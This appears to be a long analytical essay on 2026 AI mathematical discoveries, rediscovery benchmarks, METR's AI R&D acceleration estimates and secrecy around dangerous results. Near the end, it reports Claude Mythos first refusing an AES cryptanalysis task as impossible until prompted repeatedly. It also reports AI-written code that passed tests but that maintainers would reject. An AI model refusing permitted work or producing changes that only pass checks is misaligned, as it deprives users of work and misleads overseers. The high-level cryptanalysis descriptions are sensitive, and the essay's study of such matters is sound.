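When testers hide a known result from an AI system, the answer may still leak. Unsolved problems avoid this risk because they have no published answer, and AI systems solved many of them in 2026. On 26 October, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 27-year-old assumption about how quickly computers can solve certain logic puzzles. If the two models worked independently, this is a multiple discovery by two machines.

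### What the models refuted

The task in the puzzle, called 3-SAT, is to find out whether any setting of some on-off switches meets every condition on a list. Each condition involves three switches, such as "A is on, or B is off, or C is on". Trying every setting of n switches takes 2ⁿ tries, about a thousand for ten switches and a million for twenty. Computer scientists had found faster methods, but the time these took still grew exponentially.

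In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that this was unavoidable. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, explains their hypothesis in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). It holds that there is some number c, greater than zero, such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn). The new algorithms instead take roughly

2^(O(n log log n / √log n)),

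where O stands for a constant factor. No fixed c can survive this, because log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows. It shrinks extremely slowly, though. Ignoring the constant and using logarithms to base 2, it is still 0.5 when n has 78 digits, and it only gets down to 0.02 when n has more than 300,000 digits.

The algorithms are therefore useless in practice. Szeider (2026) calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's fastest version tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses (switches and conditions), far more than any computer could store.

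The refutation matters because more than 800 papers assume the hypothesis or a stronger version of it, according to a count by Anthropic reported in Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). Many argue that some other problem must be hard if 3-SAT is. Those problems may still be hard, as Fortnow points out, but the arguments need a new premise. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) offers a weaker one that the new algorithms don't contradict.

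### How independent were the two refutations?

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Model found an algorithm | 16 October | 16 October |
| Date on the paper | 17 October, revised 25 October | 26 October |
| What the algorithm does | Counts all the solutions | Counts all the solutions |
| Running time in the paper | 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)) | The same |
| What the computer-checked proof covers | A slightly slower running time, which still refutes the hypothesis | The paper's main theorem |

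The reference list of *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) gives the dates of the papers. Novaknown reports that both models found their algorithms on the same day. Neither company had published anything on the result by then, so neither model could have read the other's proof.

Anthropic (2026), in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm "with 14M output tokens and no human input". Fourteen million tokens is roughly ten million words. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. They describe OpenAI's work as independent and concurrent. This is the company's own account, but the dates support it.

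The two results are also very alike. To refute the hypothesis, a model only had to find a fast way to tell whether a puzzle has a solution. Both models found a way to count the solutions, which is harder, and both papers report the same unusual running time. Unrelated methods would be unlikely to match this closely, so I suspect the algorithms share a central idea. They certainly meet the standard of functional equivalence that Li and colleagues use for multiples.

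The same-day timing probably had a common cause. If two searchers had each been equally likely to succeed on any day since 1999, they would have succeeded on the same day only about once in 10,000 times. The simplest explanation is that both companies had built models of similar strength by October 2026 and were trying them on famous problems. That is compatible with independence in the usual sense, since Darwin and Wallace count as independent discoverers of natural selection even though Malthus influenced both.

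Another possibility is that someone at one company heard that the other had refuted the hypothesis. From that hint, they would have known there was an algorithm to find. But if both models finished on 16 October, news of a finished proof would have had to reach the other company within hours.

The models may also have drawn on the same very recent work. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts on 6 October that solved 372 open problems, several in theoretical computer science. Anthropic's model could in principle have used ideas from these manuscripts, in which case the crucial ingredient would have been only ten days old.

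### How long had the ingredients been ready?

Later proofs suggest that the ingredients were much older than that. Within two days of the announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted a simpler proof. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that a month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page proof that they call "elementary and self-contained". If a proof needs so little earlier work, somebody could probably have found it years ago. But Mazor and Pass already knew that the hypothesis was false, and they used ChatGPT extensively, so their success isn't evidence that the proof would have been easy to find.

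One reason nobody found it may be that most people in the field believed the hypothesis. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Fortnow's co-blogger Bill Gasarch published notes he had written two years earlier about why people believe conjectures of this kind. One such conjecture is that there is no much faster algorithm for 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Gasarch's first reason for believing it is that many people have looked for such an algorithm and failed, which he said "is not mathematical evidence but it is worth noting".

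The failure to find an algorithm is evidence that none exists only if people keep looking. Once a field treats an algorithm as impossible, researchers have less reason to search for it, so each further year without one is weaker evidence. Bacteriologists hardly looked for bacterial sex for much the same reason.

The unit distance conjecture had been around for even longer. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A 10-by-10 square grid with one-unit spacing has 180 such pairs, and a large grid has about 2n. A carefully scaled grid does better, as vzocca explains in *A Discovery by Accident?*, with a number of pairs that grows like

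n^(1 + c/log log n),

for some constant c, which is only just faster than n itself. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. His conjecture stood for almost eighty years, until an internal OpenAI model disproved it in May 2026.

Gasarch wrote at the time that "the needed math was known" and that such a result might be rare. OpenAI solved ten more problems in August. In *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*, Gasarch (2026) conceded that his prediction "did not age well" and guessed that 99% of theorems use known mathematics. If he is roughly right, most provable theorems are ripe as far as published results go, so ripeness doesn't help much in predicting whether somebody will prove a given theorem next year or in eighty years.

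The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is the clearest case of a result that was possible to find long before it was likely to be found. Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured in 1939 that if a polynomial map stretches volumes by the same non-zero factor everywhere, then another polynomial map can undo it. A polynomial map is a set of formulas that moves each point to another point using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. By July 2026 the AI model Fable had helped to find a counterexample in three dimensions. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that it is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would be highly unlikely to find it.

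A rough calculation shows how both can be true. Three polynomials in three variables, with no term above degree five, have 168 coefficients in total. Even if each coefficient can only be −1, 0 or 1, there are about 10⁸⁰ combinations, which is around the number of atoms in the observable universe. A computer can check any one combination almost instantly but could never check them all. A mathematician in 1939 could have checked the counterexample by hand, but would have needed some way to narrow the search to find it.

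In these cases, the main change in 2026 seems to have been the AI system doing the searching. Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* gives a good example. Players who share quantum entanglement are less likely to win many copies of a game at once than to win one. Yuen proved in 2016 that their chance of winning every copy falls at least at a certain slow rate as the number of copies grows, but he left open whether it falls exponentially. OpenAI's proof that it does starts where his paper stopped. About a month before writing about that proof, Yuen had tried the problem on GPT-5.5, which made little progress. The literature can't have changed much in a month, but OpenAI had a better model and had probably spent far more computing time on the problem. Whether a problem is ready to be solved can therefore depend on the model trying it.

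### The dispute over Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. Mathematicians had long not known whether a smooth flow could "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. The question was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that a flow can blow up under a smooth outside force. The Next Web reports that about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours. That is up to 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work for one agent.

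The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. In Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about this unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen it. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool during the previous two months, but the company says those prompts couldn't have influenced its model. OpenAI says it began its effort on 1 September, according to Axios's *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

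Willison (2026) asks how likely it is that his partial solution to a Millennium Prize problem, typed into ChatGPT, would shape a later model that helps somebody else finish first. The same question applies to anyone who does research with a chatbot. OpenAI could in principle answer it for Buckmaster by letting an outsider compare the prompts with the model's training data.

It would be harder to rule out that somebody at OpenAI heard which method looked promising, since a conversation may leave no record. If there were a thousand plausible lines of attack, a hint about which one works would provide about ten bits of information (log₂ 1000) and save the agents from trying the other 999. They would still have had to complete a very hard proof. So even if Buckmaster is right, the result is impressive evidence of what AI can do once pointed in the right direction, but it isn't evidence of independent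 discovery.

Buckmaster and Alpöge clearly had substantial results of their own. They published computer-checkable proofs on related problems in September. On 20 November they released a heavily AI-assisted proof that a flow can blow up with no outside force, as Terence Tao (November 2026) describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*. That theorem is stronger than OpenAI's, because zero force is a special case of a smooth force. But OpenAI had announced its result ten weeks earlier, so the November proof can't make Navier–Stokes an independent multiple either. It also doesn't settle what OpenAI knew in September. Until someone settles that, the Exponential Time Hypothesis is a much better case.

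### Many discoveries from a low success rate

A system that usually fails can still make hundreds of discoveries if it tries thousands of problems and something reliably discards the failures. OpenAI's system solved under 10% of the problems it was given before the October release, according to Fortnow. Since it solved 372, it must have failed on more than 3,300. Low scores on hidden papers therefore don't necessarily mean that models are far from making important discoveries. In the *Reconstruction* test, only 13.3% of the best single model's proposals matched the hidden idea, though this percentage and OpenAI's measure different things.

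The tasks also differ in what counts as success and in how much the models wrote. A proposal in *Reconstruction* had to match one particular idea, whereas any sufficiently fast algorithm would have refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Each model in *Reconstruction* gave five proposals of about 56 words each, while Anthropic's model produced the equivalent of ten million words on a single problem. A low score on *Reconstruction* is therefore weak evidence of what a model can do when it can work at length toward a clear target.

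However, people had chosen the problems. Keller, Erdős, and Impagliazzo and Paturi had all stated their conjectures precisely and made their importance widely known. The results of 2026 are strong evidence that models can solve problems people have already recognised, but much weaker evidence that they can recognise new ones.

Both companies could also discard failures reliably, because they used Lean, a program that checks whether each step of a formal proof follows from the ones before. Someone still has to check that the theorem in the file is the intended one, as Szeider did for OpenAI's, but that requires reading only a short statement, not the whole proof. Most sciences have no comparable check. If a model produced 3,700 explanations of how a disease spreads and 372 were right, biologists might need years of experiments to find out which ones.

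### When similar systems agree

Without a reliable checker, people may use agreement between AI systems as a substitute, but the value of that agreement depends on how different the systems are. Hall reports in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* that in July 2026 two teams of cryptographers submitted papers three hours apart that solved the same problem. The problem was to find an efficient way to encrypt a message so that nobody can split the encrypted version into two usable copies, without relying on unproved assumptions. Seyoon Ragavan, an MIT graduate student who had tried the problem a couple of years earlier and failed, worked on one paper. Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai wrote the other.

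Both teams credited the core ideas to the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. Ragavan and Sahai had also heard the problem at the same institute earlier that month. Ragavan let the model work for two hours at a time and redirected it when necessary, while Ananth and Sahai ran it inside a system built to propose and criticise solutions. Although the teams worked separately, they relied mainly on the same model to search for a solution, so this is closer to running one experiment twice than to the independent discoveries of Darwin and Wallace or those assumed in the Poisson model.

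Claude and OpenAI's models are less alike than two runs of GPT-5.6, but much more alike than a language model and a person. They learn from heavily overlapping collections of text, and their developers use broadly similar methods. Suppose that for half of all open problems, any capable searcher, human or model, has a 50% chance of solving each one. For the other half, language models still have a 50% chance, but people have none. Two language models searching independently will both solve about a quarter of the problems in each half, so we can't infer from their shared success which kind of problem they solved. If a language model and a person both solve a problem, it must be one that any capable searcher could have solved.

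So the two refutations are good evidence that the strongest language models of October 2026 were able to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but weaker evidence that a different kind of searcher, such as a human mathematician working alone, would soon have done so.

Similar systems can also share mistakes. That matters little for a proof that Lean has checked, which is correct however many models found it. In a field without such a check, two models might agree because they are both right or because they learned the same error from the same papers. A laboratory that wants a second opinion would learn more from repeating the experiment or using a model with very different training than from using another similar model.

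## What do rediscovery scores tell us about when research will be automated?

A rediscovery test measures how often a model reaches one particular idea, but automating research means automating the whole job, including the experiments and the decisions about what to work on. To use the scores to predict a date, a forecaster would need to know how much of research consists of finding ideas, how many ideas a laboratory has to test for each success, how often a promising question leads nowhere, and how fast the scores are rising.

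### What perfect ideas would be worth

Suppose a model could match every hidden paper, so that finding a good idea took no time at all. If finding ideas takes up a share s of the time in a research project, and everything else takes as long as before, the project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − s).

When s is 0.2, the speed-up is 1.25-fold, so a five-year project takes four years. When s is 0.5, the speed-up is twofold. A tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over 90% of the work. An imperfect model can provide most of the gain. With s at 0.2, a model that finds ideas four times as fast as people gives a speed-up of 1 / (0.8 + 0.2/4), or about 1.18.

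Nobody seems to have measured s for finding ideas, and it must vary a lot between fields. Penadés's group spent much of its time on the phage problem doing experiments, whereas a pure mathematician may spend most of a project looking for the right idea.

The formula also assumes a strict bottleneck, meaning that researchers can't make up for slow experiments by thinking harder about which ones to run. Coding figures from Anthropic suggest that real bottlenecks are looser. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If code were useful only in fixed proportion to the rest of the work, its output could grow by at most 1 / (1 − s), where s here is the share of time spent coding before the speedup. An eightfold rise would mean that coding had taken up at least seven-eighths of everyone's time, which is hard to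 believe.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, concludes from the same figure that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. The conclusion assumes that each line of code is as good as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with it. One person who replied to Kwa reports testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often. METR's *Notes* also report that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the automated tests in a well-known coding benchmark. So some of the eightfold rise is probably extra code of lower value.

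Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a looser model, in which

progress in algorithms ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments).

If computing power stays the same, researchers have to work four times as fast to double the rate of progress. Better algorithms are also only part of why models improve, since developers train them with more computing power each year. Cotra estimates that AI would have to speed up researchers by roughly four to nine times to double the overall pace. She puts the figure today nearer ten, because researchers find the easiest improvements first, so later ones take more work. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a similar conversion to estimate that researchers working four times as fast would speed up AI progress by only 1.75 times.

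In both formulas, a large gain in one input produces a much smaller gain overall, but only the first formula limits that overall gain. With s at 0.2, even perfect ideas give at most a 1.25-fold gain. Under the square-root rule, a hundredfold increase in labour gives ten times the algorithmic progress with no extra experiments, and further increases keep adding more. This seems too optimistic at the extreme, since somebody eventually has to run the experiments. The choice of formula affects a forecast much more than whether a model's match rate is 13% or 36%, and rediscovery tests provide no evidence about which formula is right.

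### How many tests for each match?

A laboratory doesn't know which proposals are right until it tests them. If a share h of proposals match the hidden idea, the laboratory needs an average of 1/h tests per match. In *Reconstruction*, the pooled match rate was 14.6% for the best single model, or about seven tests per match, and 35.6% for the team of four models, or about three tests per match.

That comparison overstates the team's performance, because a second match on the same paper is no use to a laboratory that already has the answer. The table counts matched papers instead of total matches.

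| Average number of tests needed | Best single model | Team of four models |
|---|---|---|
| Per matching proposal | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| Per paper recovered, stopping at the first match | about 7 | about 5 |
| Per paper recovered, testing all five proposals | 9.1 | 8.8 |

The middle row assumes that the single model's matches are spread evenly, while each of the team's proposals has a 60% chance of matching on three-fifths of the papers and no chance on the rest. Those assumptions roughly reproduce the results of *Reconstruction*. On the papers where the team has a chance, it needs fewer than two tests on average. Most of its tests go on papers where all five proposals fail, so a laboratory would save many tests with a model that could predict when further proposals would fail.

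How much this matters depends on how long a test takes. If a test takes ten minutes, needing three tests instead of seven saves about forty minutes. If it takes three months in a laboratory and the tests run one after another, the saving is a year. Better selection therefore matters most in fields with slow testing, such as biology and medicine, while a model with poor judgement can still do well where testing is fast.

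*Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge et al., 2026) gives a good example of fast testing. Agents tried to make a small language model more efficient in nine ways, such as by using fewer parameters, without making its predictions much worse. Each search could run 100 experiments with up to ten minutes of training each, for a maximum of about 17 hours. The best search with Claude Opus 5 cut the model from 50.3 million parameters to 13.2 million.

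Several of these agents' 32 findings resembled current research, even though nobody gave the agents a reference list chosen to fit a hidden paper. One agent saved parameters by passing data through the same block of the network several times, then let the network learn how strongly each pass should change the result. Human researchers published a closely related idea in the same year. A system can reach ideas like this even with a low success rate, because each failed attempt takes only ten minutes.

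It is less clear that the same approach would work for a full-sized model, which takes months to train. Chen, Ge and colleagues found that a program combining the agents' ideas still beat the original when they trained it for an hour, but an hour is far shorter than months. Roberta Raileanu of Google DeepMind is more pessimistic about long projects. Air Street Press' *Beyond hill climbing* (2026) reports from her talk that agents improve quickly at first on open problems and then level off, while human experts keep improving. She thinks searching is the easy part and that researchers lack a good signal for which ideas are promising.

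### The dead ends are missing

Every hidden paper describes work that succeeded well enough to be published, so a model given the paper's reference list is working in an area where there is a result to find. Working scientists don't have this assurance, and they can't answer many of the questions they pursue.

Suppose only one promising question in five leads to a publishable result. A model with a 14.6% match rate on the questions that worked out would succeed with 2.9% of its proposals overall, and a laboratory would need about 34 tests per success instead of seven. The one-in-five figure is invented, but some promising questions must fail. The match rate may also understate the model's success, because a proposal that doesn't match the hidden paper may still work.

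OpenAI's success rate of under 10% on open mathematical problems is more useful for forecasting in this respect because it counts the failures. *Auto-Research Arena* also counts them, since an experiment uses up part of the agent's budget as soon as the chip starts running, even if the program crashes. To include dead ends in other sciences, testers could start from grant proposals or preregistrations, which researchers write before they know the results.

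### One score is not a trend

Even a perfect measure of research ability would have to be taken at least twice to forecast a date, because a single score doesn't show how fast models are improving. Suppose the best model's match rate is 13.3% today and that 50% would count as automation. The rate would reach 50% in about twelve years if it rose by three percentage points a year, but in sixteen months if the odds of a match doubled every six months.

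A forecast would need scores from successive models by the same developers, each tested on results published equally long after its knowledge cutoff. Each model would need the same budget, whether in proposals, computing power or experiments. Human specialists would also have to do the same task, because without their scores nobody knows which score to extrapolate to, which is why the 50% above is arbitrary.

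No published rediscovery test seems to meet all these conditions. *Reconstruction* has 236 papers newer than any of its models and a fixed allowance of five proposals, but its models come from roughly the same period and no people took the test. *Auto-Research Arena* has a fixed budget but tests only two models. ARIA comes closest to showing a trend. It reports that scores in its invented worlds rose significantly over six months, but that is a short period, and ARIA counted only the best of three runs.

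Such a series would also need many papers. With 236 papers, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3.3 percentage points. If the testers used a new set of papers for each model, a gain of less than about nine points could easily be chance. Running the older models on the new papers as well could reduce this problem, but the training data of older models includes less of the recent work, so the papers' results would no longer be equally fresh for old and new models.

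Two models given the same experiment budget may not use the same amount of it. In *Auto-Research Arena*, the AutoScientists system ran an average of 85 of its 100 permitted experiments with Claude Opus 5, but only 30 with GPT-6 Astra. A comparison of the two models on that system would partly measure how soon each run stopped.

The trend also depends on which developers are in the series. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) gives an example from revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so their combined revenue grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose. This would have happened even if neither company's own growth rate had changed.

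### How fast is AI research already going?

More direct evidence comes from the companies that build the models. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. It estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

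The public part of the argument uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4.

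METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. If the pace is 1.4 times the old rate, which is the lower estimate, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.3 times.

This attribution is the weakest part of the estimate. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous blogger's page of comments, points out that OpenAI's models went through a similar change in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024 and finds that the best score on its index has grown almost twice as fast since then. Anthropic's change came only in late 2025, so it may just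 be the same improvement in training arriving later.

This objection is stronger than it first looks. OpenAI's progress stayed fast after 2024, when coding agents were too weak to explain it, so Anthropic's sustained pace is not in itself evidence that AI is helping. METR accepts that other factors probably influenced the start of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current pace, so outsiders can't tell whether they answer the objection. Future results might answer it. If AI is speeding up its own development, Anthropic's pace should keep rising unless new improvements become harder to find at the same rate, whereas a one-off change in training would produce a single jump.

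METR's other estimate uses pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and its loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of

−log P(next token).

The loss falls as the model gives higher probabilities to the text that actually comes next. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports this loss for models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the published figures, leaving out one internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

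The steep line covers only nine months. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that doesn't involve AI doing research. gw suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary human research and a backlog of computing power within a few months. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition. gw's explanation fits the timing well, and it implies that the loss will soon fall more slowly again.

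A sevenfold change in loss also doesn't mean that models are becoming useful seven times as fast. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Two broader indices of capability show no matching break in trend. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesized in early December that models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens, which would affect the indices but not the loss.

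Both estimates have a large advantage over rediscovery scores, because they compare successive models on a fixed scale. They also measure the result of the whole research process, so nobody has to guess how much of it consists of ideas. But each covers only one company and only AI research, so they provide little evidence about when biology or physics, where experiments are slower, might be automated.

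### Forecasts, and how past ones did

The simplest way to get a date from such measurements is to extend the trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Todd did this with Anthropic's internal data on AI research and development. In that extrapolation, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, and the work could plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. She notes that METR's report implies much shorter timelines than most outside researchers, including the team behind the "AI 2027" scenario, had projected.

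Both extrapolations start from data on one company, so they aren't an independent check on METR's estimate. Cotra's also depends on the speed-up causing further speed-up, an effect that would be weaker if nostalgebraist's objection is right. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so AI's help has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. If it grows faster than that, the pace rises further and 2027 is plausible, but if it grows more slowly, the acceleration fades.

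Estimates have changed a lot in a short time. In February 2026, Kwa used a simple model, based on the AI Futures Project's model, to predict that AI would do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra wrote that her January forecasts about software engineering felt much too conservative a month later.

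Mowshowitz adds that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and finds it odd that the result surprised so many people. About six weeks earlier, the document released with Claude Opus 5.5 had already estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5 times.

These misses are a reason to be wary of forecasts that rely on AI progress slowing soon. They are a weaker reason to move every date earlier, because there are only a few of them, all from one year, and people are more likely to mention a forecast that missed than one that came true. Kwa's date of 2032 could also still be right.

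### Do rediscovery tests understate what models can do?

There is a good case that rediscovery scores understate what AI can do, so a low score is poor evidence that research automation is far away. The tests take months to design, run and publish, and by then stronger models are usually available. FIRE-Bench mostly tested models from 2025, and AI companies' best models aren't public. The tests' budgets are also tiny compared with what companies have spent on open mathematical problems. And because each test accepts only one hidden answer, every other good idea counts as a failure.

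The tests may instead make research look easier than it is. Someone has already chosen a fruitful question and collected the relevant papers, and most tests that score proposals don't check whether the other proposals would have worked. METR's November tests, part of the evaluation described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), required more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports two of the results. Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models were still improving exponentially on tasks with checkable answers, according to the same update.

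Each case is right about a different part of research. The tests probably understate what the best models can do with a clear problem, a large budget and a reliable check, but overstate how well models would do if they had to choose the problem and decide which results to believe. The understatement matters more for AI research and mathematics, where results are often easy to check, and the overstatement matters more for sciences with slow experiments.

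Rediscovery scores currently add very little to the direct measures for predicting when research will be automated. A forecaster who had seen METR's estimates would have little reason to change a prediction after reading that a model matched 13.3% of hidden ideas. The scores could become useful for explaining where a speed-up comes from. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, so people at Anthropic still seem to supply much of the direction. If models keep getting better at well-specified tasks but no better at finding and choosing ideas in fresh rediscovery tests, people's remaining work will take up a growing share of the time and limit further gains. If scores on those tests also rise quickly, that limit is likely to be temporary.

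## What do these tests tell us about overseeing automated research?

When the ingredients of a dangerous discovery are public, keeping one paper secret delays the discovery only until somebody else makes it. If another researcher has a 3% chance of publishing the same idea each year, the top of Clancy's range for ordinary ideas, half of all withheld results would stay unpublished for more than twenty years. If AI systems raised the number of attempts tenfold, with each attempt as likely to succeed as before, the chance would rise to about 26% a year (1 − 0.97¹⁰), and half of the results would be out in a little over two years. With the same tenfold increase, half of the important ideas, which Clancy assumes have a 10% chance each year, would be out in about eight months.

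A result that nobody thinks to look for could stay hidden much longer. Withholding a paper therefore works better when its question is obscure than when a whole field is already working on it.

### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way for a computer to check that a message or website is genuine. A large quantum computer could break most of the schemes in use today, so in 2022 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened a contest for new ones. HAWK reached the third round after two years of expert review. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found a much better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000.

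HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker could exploit a certain kind of symmetry in such a lattice if they could find it efficiently. They had not settled whether HAWK's lattice had one that could be found efficiently, and Mythos found one. For the smallest version of HAWK, this cut the expected computation needed to recover a secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions are still impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers intended.

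This discovery was ripe in much the same way as Swanson's missing links, because the theorem about symmetries and the description of HAWK were both in print. The researcher had studied theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. The model could also run its own calculations, so it wasn't limited to reading.

Withholding a paper probably wouldn't have prevented the attack. NIST publishes the candidates so that outsiders can look for flaws, and the theorem would have looked like ordinary mathematics to anyone who didn't already suspect that HAWK had the symmetry. Anthropic could have kept the attack secret, but $100,000 is a small sum for a government or a large criminal group with access to a similar model.

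Anthropic instead told HAWK's designers in June, gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners, and published in July. Wetmore (2026), in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, reports that the designers then withdrew the scheme, and argues that the review process had worked. That seems right, but HAWK was an easy case because nobody was using it yet. If a model broke a scheme that banks relied on, a few months of secrecy would be valuable because it would give the banks time to switch. A short delay is worth much less when there is nothing to switch to, as with a new way to make a disease more dangerous.

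A warning can also reveal part of the secret. If HAWK's designers had withdrawn it without explanation, cryptographers would have guessed that it had a serious flaw and started looking for it.

### Could a masked test give early warning?

A government or company that knows an unpublished dangerous result could check whether a model can reach it from public sources. If the model succeeds, other people with similar models may soon succeed too, so secrecy no longer offers much protection. The method can't warn of dangers that nobody has discovered, because the tester must already know the answer.

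Failures would be less informative, as Anthropic's second attack illustrates. Its researchers asked Mythos to improve on the best attacks against AES, a widely used cipher. Cryptographers often study weakened versions of AES, which scramble a message in fewer than the full ten rounds. At first the model's replies were refusals, on the grounds that nobody could do better. A researcher then told it several times to look for hard, original ideas. Within about three days of work on a seven-round version, it found the central idea for an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. A warning test that ended after the first few runs would have classed this attack as beyond the model's ability.

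Safety filters can also cause misleading failures. In the *Reconstruction* test, Chen and colleagues found that a content filter made Claude Opus 4.8 return nothing for four medical papers. A warning test that counted blank replies as failures would measure how well the filter works, not what the model could do without it. To measure what it could do, testers would need an unfiltered model, persistent prompting and at least as much computing time as an attacker could buy.

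A success creates a different problem, because the testers then have to guard the model's answer, which is a new copy of the dangerous result. Announcing the success is also risky. Suppose cryptographers think there is one chance in a thousand that a cipher has a practical weakness. If they learned that a model had found one, they would have good reason to search for it, and so would attackers. The testers could instead announce that a model had reached three of twenty dangerous results, without naming any of them. That would give away much less, but outsiders couldn't check whether the twenty were well chosen or the three were real successes.

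Testing models on less dangerous problems avoids some of this. CryptanalysisBench, which researchers from Anthropic and several universities released on 20 July 2026, contains 191 code-breaking tasks. The Hacker News (2026) reports that five models each broke between 65% and 86% of the easier schemes and between six and twelve of the full-strength ones. If successive models break more of the full-strength schemes, the owners of similar schemes should probably start planning replacements. But the benchmark came out after Mythos found the HAWK attack, so it is not yet evidence that such scores can predict a real attack.

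### Secrecy against outside review

The same conflict arises over how fast AI research is moving. When METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said that rival developers could use the confidential details to speed up their own work.

The ripe-ingredients view gives a reason for the redactions, because knowing which methods speed up research is itself an ingredient for others who want to speed it up. A rival who learned that one of ten approaches works could skip the other nine, and everyone would have less time to prepare for stronger models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how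 to go faster. He also accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

This argument is weaker if rivals are about to find the same methods anyway, and the near-simultaneous results at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that they sometimes are. Anthropic also has a business reason to hide the information it withholds on public safety grounds. Both motives may be sincere, but readers can't see the missing evidence, so they can't tell how much of it a more impartial editor would have removed.

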